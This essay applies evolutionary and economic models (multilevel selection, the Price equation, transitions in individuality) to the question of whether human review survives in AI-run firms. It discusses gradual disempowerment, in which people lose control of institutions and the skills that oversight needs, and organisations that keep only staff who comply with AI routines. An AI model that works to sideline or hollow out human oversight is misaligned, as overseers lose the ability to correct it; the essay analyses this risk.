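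Constantine Dovrolis had earlier worked with Saamer Akhshabi on the internet's protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. Protocols come in layers, with the physical links at the bottom and applications such as email at the top. New protocols often appear at the top and bottom, while those in the middle hardly change. In their 2011 model, protocols that do the same job compete, and an hourglass forms if protocols become more specialised towards the top. Friedlander and colleagues consider this assumption about specialisation reasonable for technology but not for biology in general.

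*An explanatory evo-devo model for the developmental hourglass* (Akhshabi, Sarda and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain why embryos of different animals seem to look most alike midway through development, a pattern called the hourglass, although biologists still debate how real it is. If parts simply became harder to change as more came to depend on them, the earliest stage should be the most rigid. In the model, each early gene controls many genes in the next stage, but those genes have many other controllers and can usually still work without one of them. Late genes have few connections to lose. Changes are most dangerous in the middle, where losing a few connections can set off a chain of failures. The hourglass did not appear when genes were equally specialised at every stage.

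A part that many others depend on may still be free to change if each of those others has a backup. In the earlier calculation, this backup lowers the 1 per cent chance of breakage. Gene activity in fruit flies and thale cress fits the model's predictions, but nobody has enough data to test its main assumption directly.

### Does everything freeze in the end?

Jaroslav Flegr and Jan Toman, biologists at Charles University in Prague, have a more sweeping and contested theory called frozen evolution. It starts from stability-based sorting, in which things that change easily disappear, so those that resist change accumulate. They argue that lineages of sexually reproducing organisms therefore gradually lose the ability to produce major innovations. Dividing the body into modules delays this loss, but the modules eventually freeze too. Recovering much of this ability probably requires a move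 to a higher level of organisation, as when single cells joined to form animals.

The sorting step is sound and applies to offices as well as organisms. Suppose a public agency has 100 procedures. Half are easy to abolish and have a 20 per cent chance of disappearing each year, while the other half have a 1 per cent chance. If the agency adds no new ones, about 51 will remain after ten years, and 45 of those will be from the hard-to-abolish half, even though no procedure has become harder to abolish. This is a reason for caution about old human sign-offs, which may have been hard to remove from the start rather than becoming so with age.

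The conclusion that innovation must decline is much less secure. It depends on parts freezing faster than they thaw or new ones arrive, which the sorting argument alone doesn't establish. In the simulations by Siyari and colleagues, even the most central parts were eventually replaced. Toman and Flegr cite fossil evidence that groups of organisms become less varied in form over time, but this could have other causes, such as competitors filling the available niches. They also concede that simple traits like hair colour stay easy to change, and that lineages may get better at small adaptations even as large ones become rarer.

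### How frozen parts change after all

Even the genetic code has changed in places. Biologists found the first exceptions in the early 1980s, when they sequenced the DNA of human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. In that DNA, a codon that means "stop" elsewhere codes for the amino acid tryptophan. Human mitochondrial DNA has instructions for only 13 proteins, and the earlier formula gives a change with 13 dependents an 88 per cent chance of breaking nothing. Koonin cites a survey of 23 variant codes and notes that such variants occur mainly in mitochondria and similar structures and in bacteria with small genomes. Each variant involves only one or two reassignments, usually of stop signals or codons for rare amino acids.

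Laboratories have gone further by first changing the genes that depend on the part of the code they want to remove. Jason Chin's group in Cambridge built Syn61, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that uses 61 codons. *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* explains that the group replaced all known uses of three codons with synonyms, which left the proteins unchanged. The group could then delete the machinery that read those codons, because nothing needed it any more. According to Smithsonian Magazine, replacing the codons took 18,000 changes in 2019.

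The same group's Syn57 does without seven codons, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* reports over 101,000 recoded codons. Syn57 is alive but grows slowly. It takes four hours to double its numbers, while ordinary *E. coli* takes about one (The New York Times, 2025). In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026) removed more codons from a smaller system. They eliminated 13 from several genes that make up about a fifth of the protein-coding sequence in an alga's chloroplasts, and every strain could still photosynthesise.

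Koonin had already concluded from earlier recoded bacteria that different genetic codes may be about equally good, and that the obstacle to switching codes is getting through the half-changed stages in between. Evolution has to do this one mutation at a time, and the organism has to survive every stage. An engineer can instead rewrite the genome on a computer and build only the finished version.

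Another approach leaves the frozen part unchanged. According to Pixel Magazine's *Cientistas fazem duas cópias do código genético correr em paralelo* (2026), a group led by the geneticist George Church has made two genetic codes work side by side, so far only outside living cells. This is a bypass, because whatever depends on the standard code can keep using it while new proteins use the other one.

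Engineers have had to do the same on the internet. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, which sits at the waist of the hourglass, has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses. A successor with vastly more has existed since the 1990s, but switching to it requires changes by network operators, equipment makers and software firms worldwide, and the two versions still run side by side. Meanwhile, address translation relieved the shortage, and a household could adopt it by installing a router, without anyone else's agreement. The router lets many devices share one public address by rewriting the address on each outgoing message and recording which device should get the reply.

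The workaround then became an obstacle. Many address translators and firewalls let through only TCP and UDP, the two most common transport protocols, so a completely new one would not reach much of the internet. When Google's engineers wanted faster connections than TCP could give, they therefore built their new protocol, QUIC, on top of UDP. They put TCP's functions into applications, which are easier to update than operating systems. They also encrypted most of QUIC's control information, which keeps equipment along the route from reading it and coming to depend on its details. QUIC became an official internet standard in 2021.

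Features that nobody uses have the opposite problem, because they can stop working without anyone noticing. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has a procedure for a browser and a server to agree on a version. New versions were rare, so this procedure was seldom tested, and some servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise. The designers of TLS 1.3 had to make it look like the previous version and signal the real one elsewhere. Some browsers now include random, meaningless values in their messages, a practice known as GREASE, so that servers that can't handle unfamiliar values fail early, while they are still easy to fix.

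### What would freeze a human decision?

Being slow does not by itself keep a step from changing, as Allianz's quick replacement of its old claims process shows. A slow step survives only if removing it is expensive. Firms also resist change for reasons of their own, a tendency sociologists call structural inertia. Pressure to cut costs could either preserve a slow step or remove it. In the simulations by Siyari and colleagues, similar pressure preserved the core because new strings took less work to build from existing parts. It would preserve a human review only if new services were cheaper to build around that review than without it.

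A decision's position in a process also affects how it becomes entrenched. In Kremer's model, quality is worth most at the end of a process, which is where many institutions put a human sign-off. No later step in the process can depend on a final sign-off, so if it is entrenched, the parts that depend on it must be outside the process, in the law, the appeals system or the auditors' records. An early decision, such as a doctor's diagnosis, can have a whole course of treatment that depends on it.

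Dependence also protects only the features that other parts of the system use. Chin's group could swap one codon for a synonym because a protein depends on the amino acid, and usually not on which codon encoded it. Similarly, a payment system needs an approval code, and an auditor may need a name and a date, but neither would fail if the person named had never opened the file. At Cigna, state law may have firmly entrenched the doctors' signatures but not the judgement behind them. A step can therefore stay fixed while the review becomes nominal. Judgement becomes entrenched when later steps use its content, for example when an appeals panel questions the reviewer's reasons or a nurse plans care from the reviewer's findings.

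The comparison with biology is weakest where people can plan. Managers can list everything that depends on a sign-off, rewrite it all, and then remove the sign-off, much as Chin's group did with codons. AI agents that rewrite software with little effort should make this easier, so a sign-off is probably becoming less protected by the firm's own programs depending on it. A statute or a contract is harder to change because other people have to agree.

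If people rarely override the machine, few other parts of the institution rely on their power to do so, and that power can decay like version negotiation in TLS. Suppose a claims handler is allowed to halt automatic payouts but has not done so for three years. After several software updates, the button may no longer reach the payment system. The staff who answer customers' calls may have no procedure for a halted claim, and the handler may not know who can restart the payments. Planting faults to test whether reviewers notice them would not reveal these problems if the test ended when the reviewer raised the alarm. A regular drill in which the handler stops some real payments would show whether the rest of the institution can still respond.

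## When selection acts on whole organisations, what happens to the people inside them?

Human review can be so entrenched in a firm that nobody there could remove it, and still disappear from the industry if the firm loses its customers to rivals that never had it. Review can also cover a growing share of the industry's work even as every firm cuts back on it, if the firms that keep the most review grow fastest. Predicting the outcome therefore requires considering competition both within and between firms.

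Biologists study such cases using the theory of multilevel selection, in which selection acts at the same time on units and on the groups they form. In the classic example, altruism, selfish individuals do better than altruists within any one group, but groups with more altruists leave more offspring. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies that empirically support the theory, on organisms from viruses to humans. They counted a study as support if it measured selection at several levels, even if the group level turned out to matter little. They also left business and management research out of their main search, so the count provides evidence about biology but hardly any about firms.

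### The Price equation, term by term

The two-level Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, splits a change in the average of some trait into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition inside them. Suppose insurers consist of units, such as branch offices, and each unit either keeps real human review of its claims or has given it up. In each round a unit's business is multiplied by a growth factor. For firms of equal size,

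w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E[Cov(w, z)]

On the left, Δp̄ is the change in the overall share of units that review, and w̄ is the average growth factor of all units. On the right, p is the share of reviewing units in a firm, and W is that firm's average growth factor. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so the between-firm term, Cov(W, p), is positive if firms with more review grow faster. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats this term as the formal definition of group selection. In the within-firm term, w is a single unit's growth factor, and z is 1 if that unit reviews and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is calculated within each firm, and E averages the results over firms.

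This version assumes that units never switch between reviewing and not reviewing. *The Price Equation Program* gives a more general form, in which the second term covers any change inside a group, whatever its cause, including an order from head office to abolish review.

Suppose two insurers are the same size, but 80 per cent of units review in one and 20 per cent in the other. Review takes time, so a reviewing unit has a basic growth factor of 1.0 and any other unit has 1.2. Every unit also gains b times its firm's share of reviewing units, because customers trust a firm that makes fewer mistakes, and that trust helps even the units that don't review. With b = 0.5, the first round looks like this.

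| | Insurer with 80% review | Insurer with 20% review |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of reviewing units | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Growth factor of other units | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Average growth factor | 1.44 | 1.26 |
| Share of units that review afterwards | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The firm with more review is 0.3 above the average share of review and 0.09 above the average growth factor, and the other firm is the same distances below. The between-firm term is 0.3 × 0.09 = +0.027. Inside each firm the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.0 − 1.2) = −0.032. These sum to −0.005, which divided by the average growth factor of 1.35 gives a change of −0.0037. Review falls from 50 per cent of all units to 49.6 per cent.

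A larger shared benefit changes the between-firm term and leaves the within-firm term alone.

| b | Between-firm term | Within-firm term | Share of all units that review after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.018 | −0.032 | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | +0.027 | −0.032 | 49.6% |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.032 | 50.9% |

At b = 0.7, review becomes more common across the industry even though it falls inside both insurers, to 78.0 per cent in one and 17.5 per cent in the other, so a manager at either would see only the decline.

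The tipping point is where the two terms cancel. The between-firm term is (b − 0.2) × 0.09, where 0.09 is the variance of the firms' shares. Setting it equal to 0.032 gives b = 0.56. Review lowers a unit's growth by 0.2, so its benefit to the firm, b, has to be nearly three times that loss before review spreads.

In the row for b = 0, review brings the firm no shared benefit, yet the between-firm term is −0.018 because the second insurer has more of the fast-growing units. *Beyond formal equivalence* makes the general point that a between-group term can reflect selection on individuals, and that we can tell how much of it is due to the group only if we know the underlying process. One remedy is contextual analysis, which regresses each unit's growth on its own trait and its group's. In this example it would exactly recover both the 0.2 in growth that a unit loses by reviewing and the shared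 benefit b.

### Why an early rise may not last

The case at b = 0.7 looks worse over more rounds. Review climbs to 53 per cent of all units after five rounds, then falls back below half by the ninth. By then the insurer that started with more review has 87 per cent of the business, so competition between the two firms can do little more to raise the overall share of review. Within that insurer, branches without review have kept outgrowing those with it, and the share of its branches that review has dropped from 80 to 56 per cent.

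Selection between firms depends on differences between firms, and the tipping point is very sensitive to them.

| Share of reviewing units in the two insurers | b needed for review to spread |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.2 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.31 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.56 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 5.0 |

If all insurers bought the same claims software and set it up the same way, they would move towards the bottom of this table. Review might then be as valuable to each firm as before, but competition would no longer reward it.

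A firm can also change the within-firm term directly. If each head office fixed the proportion of its branches that review, faster-growing branches could not crowd out the others. The within-firm term would then be zero, and review would spread whenever b exceeded 0.2. All of this assumes that markets make better firms grow at the expense of worse ones, which is an empirical question.

### Adding AI systems to the equation

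The insurers' branches are all of one kind, whereas a real claims department contains people and AI agents, which succeed or fail in different ways. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the two-level equation to such organisations. Instead of review, the trait is performance, π, and the subscripts h and ai stand for humans and AI systems:

w̄ × Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(w_h, π_h)] + E[Cov(w_ai, π_ai)] + E[Cov(w_h, π_ai)] + E[Cov(w_ai, π_h)]

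The between-group term is as before, with Π for a group's average performance. The within-group terms are separate for people and for AI systems. A person's "fitness", w_h, could be promotion, pay or decision-making authority, and an AI system's could be how often staff use it or how much computing power it gets. The human term is positive where good work leads to promotion, and negative where an organisation holds its best performers back.

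The second-to-last term pairs people's fitness with the performance of AI systems, and is positive if successful people get the better AI tools. The last term pairs the fitness of AI systems with people's performance, and is negative if a firm gives its most successful AI systems to its weakest staff to bring them up to standard.

These cross terms may not belong in a Price equation. *Price's equation made clear* points out that every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, but not every covariance represents selection. The equation relates each thing's growth to its own trait. A claims handler's promotion and a software agent's accuracy belong to different things, and a correlation between them doesn't by itself make anything more common.

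There is one case in which the cross terms do follow. Suppose the unit is a pair, one person with one AI system, which the firm expands or closes as a whole, and suppose the pair's fitness and performance are simply the sums of its members'. Then

Cov(w_h + w_ai, π_h + π_ai)

multiplies out into exactly the four within-group terms that Harré lists. If people and AI systems instead come and go separately, the algebra gives a different result. Besides the terms for people and for AI there is one for the gap between the two kinds, which is large when AI systems multiply faster than people and also perform differently. That is the term that would register people being replaced, and Harré's equation has no separate place for it.

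Harré defines the cross terms rather than deriving them, so outside the special case of pairs they are best read as a proposal about what to measure. The proposal could still be useful, since a firm might want to know whether its most careful or its most careless reviewers work with its most heavily used AI systems. But Harré lists measuring these terms with real company data as an open problem.

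Another part of the paper, on competition between sets of rules, bears more directly on review. A rule set's success is

V = f − c

where f is the benefit it brings through the behaviour of people and AI systems, and c is what it costs to run, including monitoring and enforcement. Rule sets with an above-average V become more common. Harré's example of a rule is a penalty that grows with each offence, applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Cheating saves a player one year in jail, so it stops paying once the penalty exceeds a year. For the two insurers, the equivalent would be a head office that cuts the growth of non-reviewing branches by more than 0.2, which turns the within-firm term positive. The cost of catching them then comes out of the firm's own growth.

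Rapid change makes such penalties hard to set. Harré notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutional rules take months or years. A penalty that made skipping review unprofitable in January could be far too small by June.

### A simulation of how habits of using AI spread

Habits compete inside a firm, as branches do, when staff copy colleagues who seem to be doing well. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for two ways of using generative AI. "Complement" users ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let it produce most of the output. The simulation is about creative and cultural skills, but reviewers face a similar choice between forming a judgement with the AI's help and accepting its judgement.

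In each generation, every simulated person tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. The result is a random draw,

new skill ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

where z is the skill of the best person, α is the typical loss in copying, and β is the spread of results. (The Gumbel distribution describes the best of several attempts.) Both uses of AI reduce the loss and the spread. In the main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitute use halves both.

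The spread matters because the next generation learns from the best person, not the average one. With illustrative values of 3 for α, 1 for β and 1,000 group members, the formula gives the following results, measured from the previous generation's highest skill level.

| How everyone uses AI | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −2.4 | +4.5 |
| As a complement | −1.9 | +4.7 |
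| As a substitute | −1.2 | +2.2 |

Substitute use helps the average person most and slows the advance of the best by half. In the simulation, a population that started with some substitute users led at first, but one that started with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and the more skilled someone is, the more likely others are to copy them. When anyone can meet anyone, substitute use always wins, because at any moment its users are doing better than those around them. Nobody notices that the whole population is progressing more slowly, because they have nothing to compare it with.

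Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. At first, nobody in one group used AI, 10 per cent of another were complement users, and 10 per cent of the third were substitute users. Groups in this model don't grow or shrink, but habits of AI use spread between them when members of a stagnating group meet more skilled outsiders and copy them.

Complement use took over only when people met mostly members of their own group. In one run it did so with 85 per cent of encounters reserved for the group, but across 100 runs it spread only above about 90 per cent. The remaining encounters could be with anyone, including group members, so with three equal groups and 90 per cent reserved, fewer than 7 encounters in 100 were with an outsider. When a smaller share was reserved, complement use sometimes rose by chance, but substitute users then moved in and displaced it, much as review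 rose and fell at the two insurers.

Few firms are that closed. Staff change jobs, consultants carry methods from client to client, and competitors buy the same software, so Zhong and colleagues recommend protecting the boundaries between organisations and using a variety of AI models. The threshold deserves little weight because it depends on the model's settings, and they say the model lacks strong empirical validation. The model also leaves out that AI may let people go through more rounds of learning in the same time, which could make up for slower progress in each. The more dependable lesson is that a habit that burdens individuals immediately but benefits the group slowly needs some isolation to last.

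### When a group becomes an individual

In a few cases, selection between groups has outweighed selection within them so completely that the groups became individuals. In this process, called a transition in individuality, formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Single cells formed animals and plants in this way, and solitary insects formed colonies. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite relatives such as the cells descended from one egg, from egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners. The complex cells that make up animals and plants came from an egalitarian transition between two microbes.

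For a group to evolve adaptations of its own, selection between groups has to outweigh selection within them. In the insurer example, the within-firm term must shrink to almost nothing and stay there. Selection among the cells of a body stays this weak partly because the cells all come from one cell and so have nearly the same genes, and partly because the body suppresses cells that multiply when they shouldn't.

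Okasha warns against assuming that cooperation leads to such a transition. Multicellular life has arisen at least sixteen times, but the great majority of bacterial lineages have stayed single-celled for billions of years. Groups whose members cooperate to some extent but also compete may be stable.

Where a transition does happen, the parts lose autonomy. Genes on a chromosome can no longer copy themselves independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants outside it. The parts also lose internal structures of their own and become simpler, which the biologist Daniel McShea calls the complexity drain. *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) compares a free-living single-celled organism with a skin cell. The free-living cell has to swim, feed, defend itself and reproduce, and needs separate structures for each.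 A skin cell mainly has to stay attached to its neighbours, because the blood delivers its food and other cells handle reproduction. Selection on the whole animal favours cells that don't carry structures they no longer use.

The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes in the same way. Something similar can happen to an office job. A claims handler who used to telephone customers, inspect receipts and consult the policy may end up only approving a summary. The resemblance is loose, because only the job has lost parts, not the person doing it.

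### Could people and AI form a new individual?

Evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier have suggested that people and AI might go through such a transition together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that growing dependence on each other could turn the two from interacting agents into a single unit on which selection acts. According to the institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on partner choice, careers and education, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. At the extreme, AI would be the centre that handles information and coordinates behaviour, while people supplied energy, bodies and reproduction.

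Rainey and Hochberg's model is the complex cell, which arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because AI didn't begin as a separate lineage. People made it, as they made agriculture and language.

Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the wholes, but it doesn't reassure anyone who cares about the parts, because a cell can be a great evolutionary success without its mitochondria having any control over what it does.

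The proposal requires heredity as well as mutual dependence. People depend heavily on wheat, for example, but a farmer and a field don't reproduce as a unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested that human-AI pairs could acquire heredity if society gave each child an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. This rule would make new pairs resemble the pairs they came from without any change in biology, and selection could then act on the pairs.

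*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes. "Autogenic" means the new component arises from within a lineage, as AI does, instead of joining from outside.

On the route closest to present conditions, AI systems persist and improve through retraining but don't reproduce. Today's large language models broadly fit this. They can change which people and practices succeed, much as a new climate would, but people and AI don't form a new individual together, because the combination has no offspring.

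Another route starts with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve. People could form partnerships with these lineages, like species in symbiosis. The partners' interests could diverge, so they would need a way to punish or leave a partner that cheats.

The remaining route is for children to inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a real transition, because variation, reproduction and heredity would all belong to the human-AI combination from the start.

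As the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains, Rainey's paper sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise such a transition. Rainey doesn't forecast any of these outcomes.

### Firms with copyable routines

The passage in Rainey's paper most relevant to human oversight is a short one about businesses. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. A new firm may hire people from an old one and imitate its methods, yet much of what made the old firm work stays behind in the habits of its staff. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision structures, somebody could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people around it. The new organisation would resemble its parent, and markets could begin to select among lines of descent. Rainey expects such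 organisations to select, train or keep people "insofar as they comply" with the AI's routines and decisions.

The argument has some force, because selection can act on organisations only if copies resemble the originals, and staff who keep overriding the system make each copy turn out differently. Cigna's denial system already limited this kind of variation, since the list in the software determined which claims failed and any doctor willing to sign could fill the human role.

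But resemblance is only a precondition for selection. Selection spreads whatever makes organisations grow, which could include routines for seeking people's judgement. An AI system might be instructed to send doubtful claims to a person, wait for the answer and act on it. If this prevents expensive mistakes, organisations that copy the instruction should outgrow those whose staff merely obey.

In the example of the two insurers, suppose each new firm starts as copies of a single branch, much as most animals start life as a single cell. Then either all of its branches review or none do, as in the top row of the table of tipping points. Branches that review no longer compete with branches in the same firm that don't, so review spreads if b is above 0.2 instead of 0.56.

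Copying therefore strengthens selection between firms but doesn't determine which practices it favours. If careful review wins customers, copying routines could spread it faster than ordinary competition does. If outsiders bear the losses from a bad decision, like the patients whose claims Cigna refused, b is small even when review would prevent a lot of harm, and compliant staff have the advantage that Rainey predicts. The passage is speculation in an opinion article and includes no data on firms, so it can't show which situation is more common.

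### McShea's four doubts

*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that closed tribes, together with their cultures, became a kind of higher-level organism more than half a million years ago. McShea doubts that human societies have gone far in this direction, or even that they are changing in the same way as in earlier transitions. His four reasons concern societies of all sizes and don't mention AI, but we can ask whether each applies to firms that run on copyable routines.

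Such routines would most weaken the objection about reproduction. McShea distinguishes three ways selection can work: an entity can outlast its rivals, like a microbe that survives as a cyst; outgrow them, like a stand of aspen spreading over a hillside; or leave more offspring. Only reproduction tests many variants at once, so McShea credits it with producing complex adaptations. Human societies mostly persist or grow, and probably most leave no daughter societies. An AI system that contains a firm's routines could change that, because an owner could start a hundred slightly different copies in a month and keep the most profitable.

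A hundred copies would count as offspring only if they succeeded or failed separately and passed on their own differences. Central updates would work against this by making all the copies alike again. If the copies share one owner, one budget and one set of updates, they are closer to the branches of an aspen, and making more of them is growth rather than reproduction.

McShea also points to people's weak division of labour. An ant may have a worker's body for life, and a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, whereas a firefighter can become a pianist. Copyable routines would not change that, but they could introduce a division that McShea considers crucial in other species, between the few members that found the next generation and the many that don't. At present, almost any small group of people could in principle start a new society. If a firm's know-how were all in its AI system,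 a group of employees who left without a copy might be unable to start a similar firm. The software would then act as the firm's reproductive cells and the staff as the rest of its body.

Another doubt is that human groups have blurred boundaries. Selection needs entities to act on, and McShea defines an entity as a set of elements with many connections to each other and fewer to anything outside. A person may belong to a family, a profession, a tennis club and a town, and these groups overlap instead of nesting as cells do in organs. AI could sharpen or blur the boundaries. A firm whose staff work mainly through its own private system may become more self-contained. Firms that rent the same models from the same suppliers become more connected, and their agents may deal with each other all day. The simulation by Zhong and colleagues needed strong boundaries for a related reason, since groups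 that exchange too much become too similar for selection to act on their differences.

The last reason for doubt is that people show little sign of a complexity drain. McShea mentions some evidence that human brains have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but finds it inconclusive, and human anatomy has lost nothing comparable to what cells lost when they formed bodies. McShea adds that a human could probably survive alone in the wild, which none of our cells could do, as far as anyone knows. Copyable routines would do little to weaken this objection. Reviewers may lose skills through lack of practice, and McShea does expect a drain to affect behaviour as well as anatomy. But reviewers' children don't inherit the loss, and the firm can hire people trained elsewhere, at least while other places still train people.

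McShea calls much of the case "impressionistic" and lists the data that would test it, including how people's connections cluster and how often societies reproduce. Researchers could collect similar data on firms, such as how many new organisations start from a copied AI system, how closely they resemble their parent after a year, and whether those that keep human review grow faster or slower than those that don't.

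## Is competition strong enough to remove slow human decisions?

The fear that careful firms will lose to careless ones rests mostly on argument, because there are few figures to test it. The best-known version is what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions bit by bit, without any sudden jump in what AI can do or any plotting by AI systems. The argument can be reduced to five premises.

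1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people's deliberate influence weakens too, since workers whom nobody needs have less money to spend and little to gain by striking.
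4. Firms and states that keep people involved anyway lose ground to those that don't.
5. Economic, political and cultural power feed each other, so a loss in one area spreads to the rest.

If all five hold, people could permanently lose control of their institutions even though every manager and minister made a reasonable choice.

Some evidence that institutions serve people because they need them comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be freer to ignore citizens. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, shows that the effect isn't automatic.

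The premise about competition matters most for human decision points, because without competitive pressure an institution that valued human judgement could keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, so that companies with strict human oversight fall behind. They add that employing people means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules, which mostly don't apply to AI systems. A firm could therefore gain by replacing a reviewer with software that did the job slightly worse.

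### Judgement that goes unused

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that bypassing human judgement erodes people's capacity to judge. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting risks that build up slowly. Once AI systems direct attention and money, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and institutions bypass it. They also move the analysts who could have spotted a slow-building risk to the latest emergency, until those analysts give up and leave. Once expertise falls below some level, rebuilding it costs more than a sensible institution would spend. People still vote and approve budgets, but they can no longer contest what the AI recommends.

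The earlier arithmetic for spoiled-food claims shows how such a loop could work. Suppose the agents are wrong 6 per cent of the time and a wrong decision costs 250 dollars. If reviewers catch half of the errors, a six-dollar review prevents an average loss of 7.50 dollars, so it is worth doing. Now suppose the office bypasses the reviewers for most claims, and through lack of practice they catch only 30 per cent of errors. The same review then prevents an average loss of 4.50 dollars, which is less than it costs. On its own figures, the office would be right to drop the review, even though its decision to bypass the reviewers made them less effective.

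Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise argues that long-term use of AI systems degrades the mental skills that oversight requires. The paper urges developers to design agents that keep those skills in use. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline can start earlier, because people stop training for work they expect AI to take over.

In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 if institutions adopt standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers deserve little weight because they come from a model rather than an observed institution. Sahoo also doesn't give enough support for the claim of irreversibility, since a firm can still hire reviewers trained elsewhere unless the whole profession has stopped practising.

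### How markets are supposed to select

Long before AI, economists debated whether competition weeds out bad practices. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Before long, everyone still driving would be on that road. An observer could predict this without assuming that any of the drivers knew where the petrol was. Similarly, firms that make profits survive, whether those profits come from skill or luck. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) used a similar argument to defend treating firms as if they maximised profits, since firms that fell far short of doing so were unlikely to last.

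On this view, an insurer wouldn't have to work out whether human review is profitable, because competition would shrink the insurers that got it wrong. But Alchian's version is weaker than Friedman's. A firm needs to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit, so a slow firm is safe as long as its competitors are slow too.

Selection also works only if firms keep doing what made them successful. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) compare genes to a firm's routines, the regular ways it makes things, hires people or approves payments. Profitable firms expand and use their routines on a larger scale, while firms whose profits fall too low start looking for better routines to invent or copy. A firm that does well enough may keep an inefficient routine for years.

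Nelson and Winter also saw a routine as a truce between people with different interests. In an insurance company, sales staff may want to pay claims quickly while finance staff want to refuse more of them, and both may accept that a claims professional decides. Removing that decision would reopen the dispute, so managers have a reason to keep it while profits are good.

### How long inefficient firms survive

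Firms in the same industry differ in productivity far more than they should if markets selected as strictly as Friedman suggested. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reported that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five in China and India. Some of this reflects differences in prices or quality that the data miss, but plants typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of their advantage or shortfall from one year to the next.

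Newer estimates show no sign of the gaps closing. Joint statistics from the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that a manufacturing plant at the 75th percentile of productivity typically produces more than twice as much per hour of work as one at the 25th. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, found that output per worker grew by 2.8 per cent a year at the world's leading manufacturers from 2001 to 2013, compared with 0.6 per cent at other firms.

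Less productive plants are more likely to close, so competition does remove some inefficiency. But the productivity gaps that persist within industries are far larger than the cost of most reviews. Spending six dollars to check a 250-dollar claim adds 2.4 per cent to its cost. Suppose firms that keep human review start with half of an industry's business, firms without it grow faster by a fixed percentage each year, and no firm ever changes its practice. The share of business under review then falls to a tenth after the following time.

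| Yearly growth advantage of firms without review | Years until review covers a tenth of business |
|---|---|
| 1% | 221 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 5 |

An advantage of 1 per cent would take two centuries to have the effect that an advantage of 50 per cent has in five years. A small saving on claims handling probably belongs near the top of the table, particularly since Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that the link between a US firm's productivity and its later growth had weakened since the 1980s. The bottom rows are more realistic where customers can see a delay and switch immediately, as happened on stock exchanges after trading rules exposed slow venues to faster rivals.

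Selection between firms can also be abrupt. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines reduce their human share gradually as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only ones. The model compares the industry before the improvement and after it has settled, so it doesn't show how many years the change would take in a real industry. Still, if the model is right, a long period in which human-only firms remain competitive is weak evidence that they will last.

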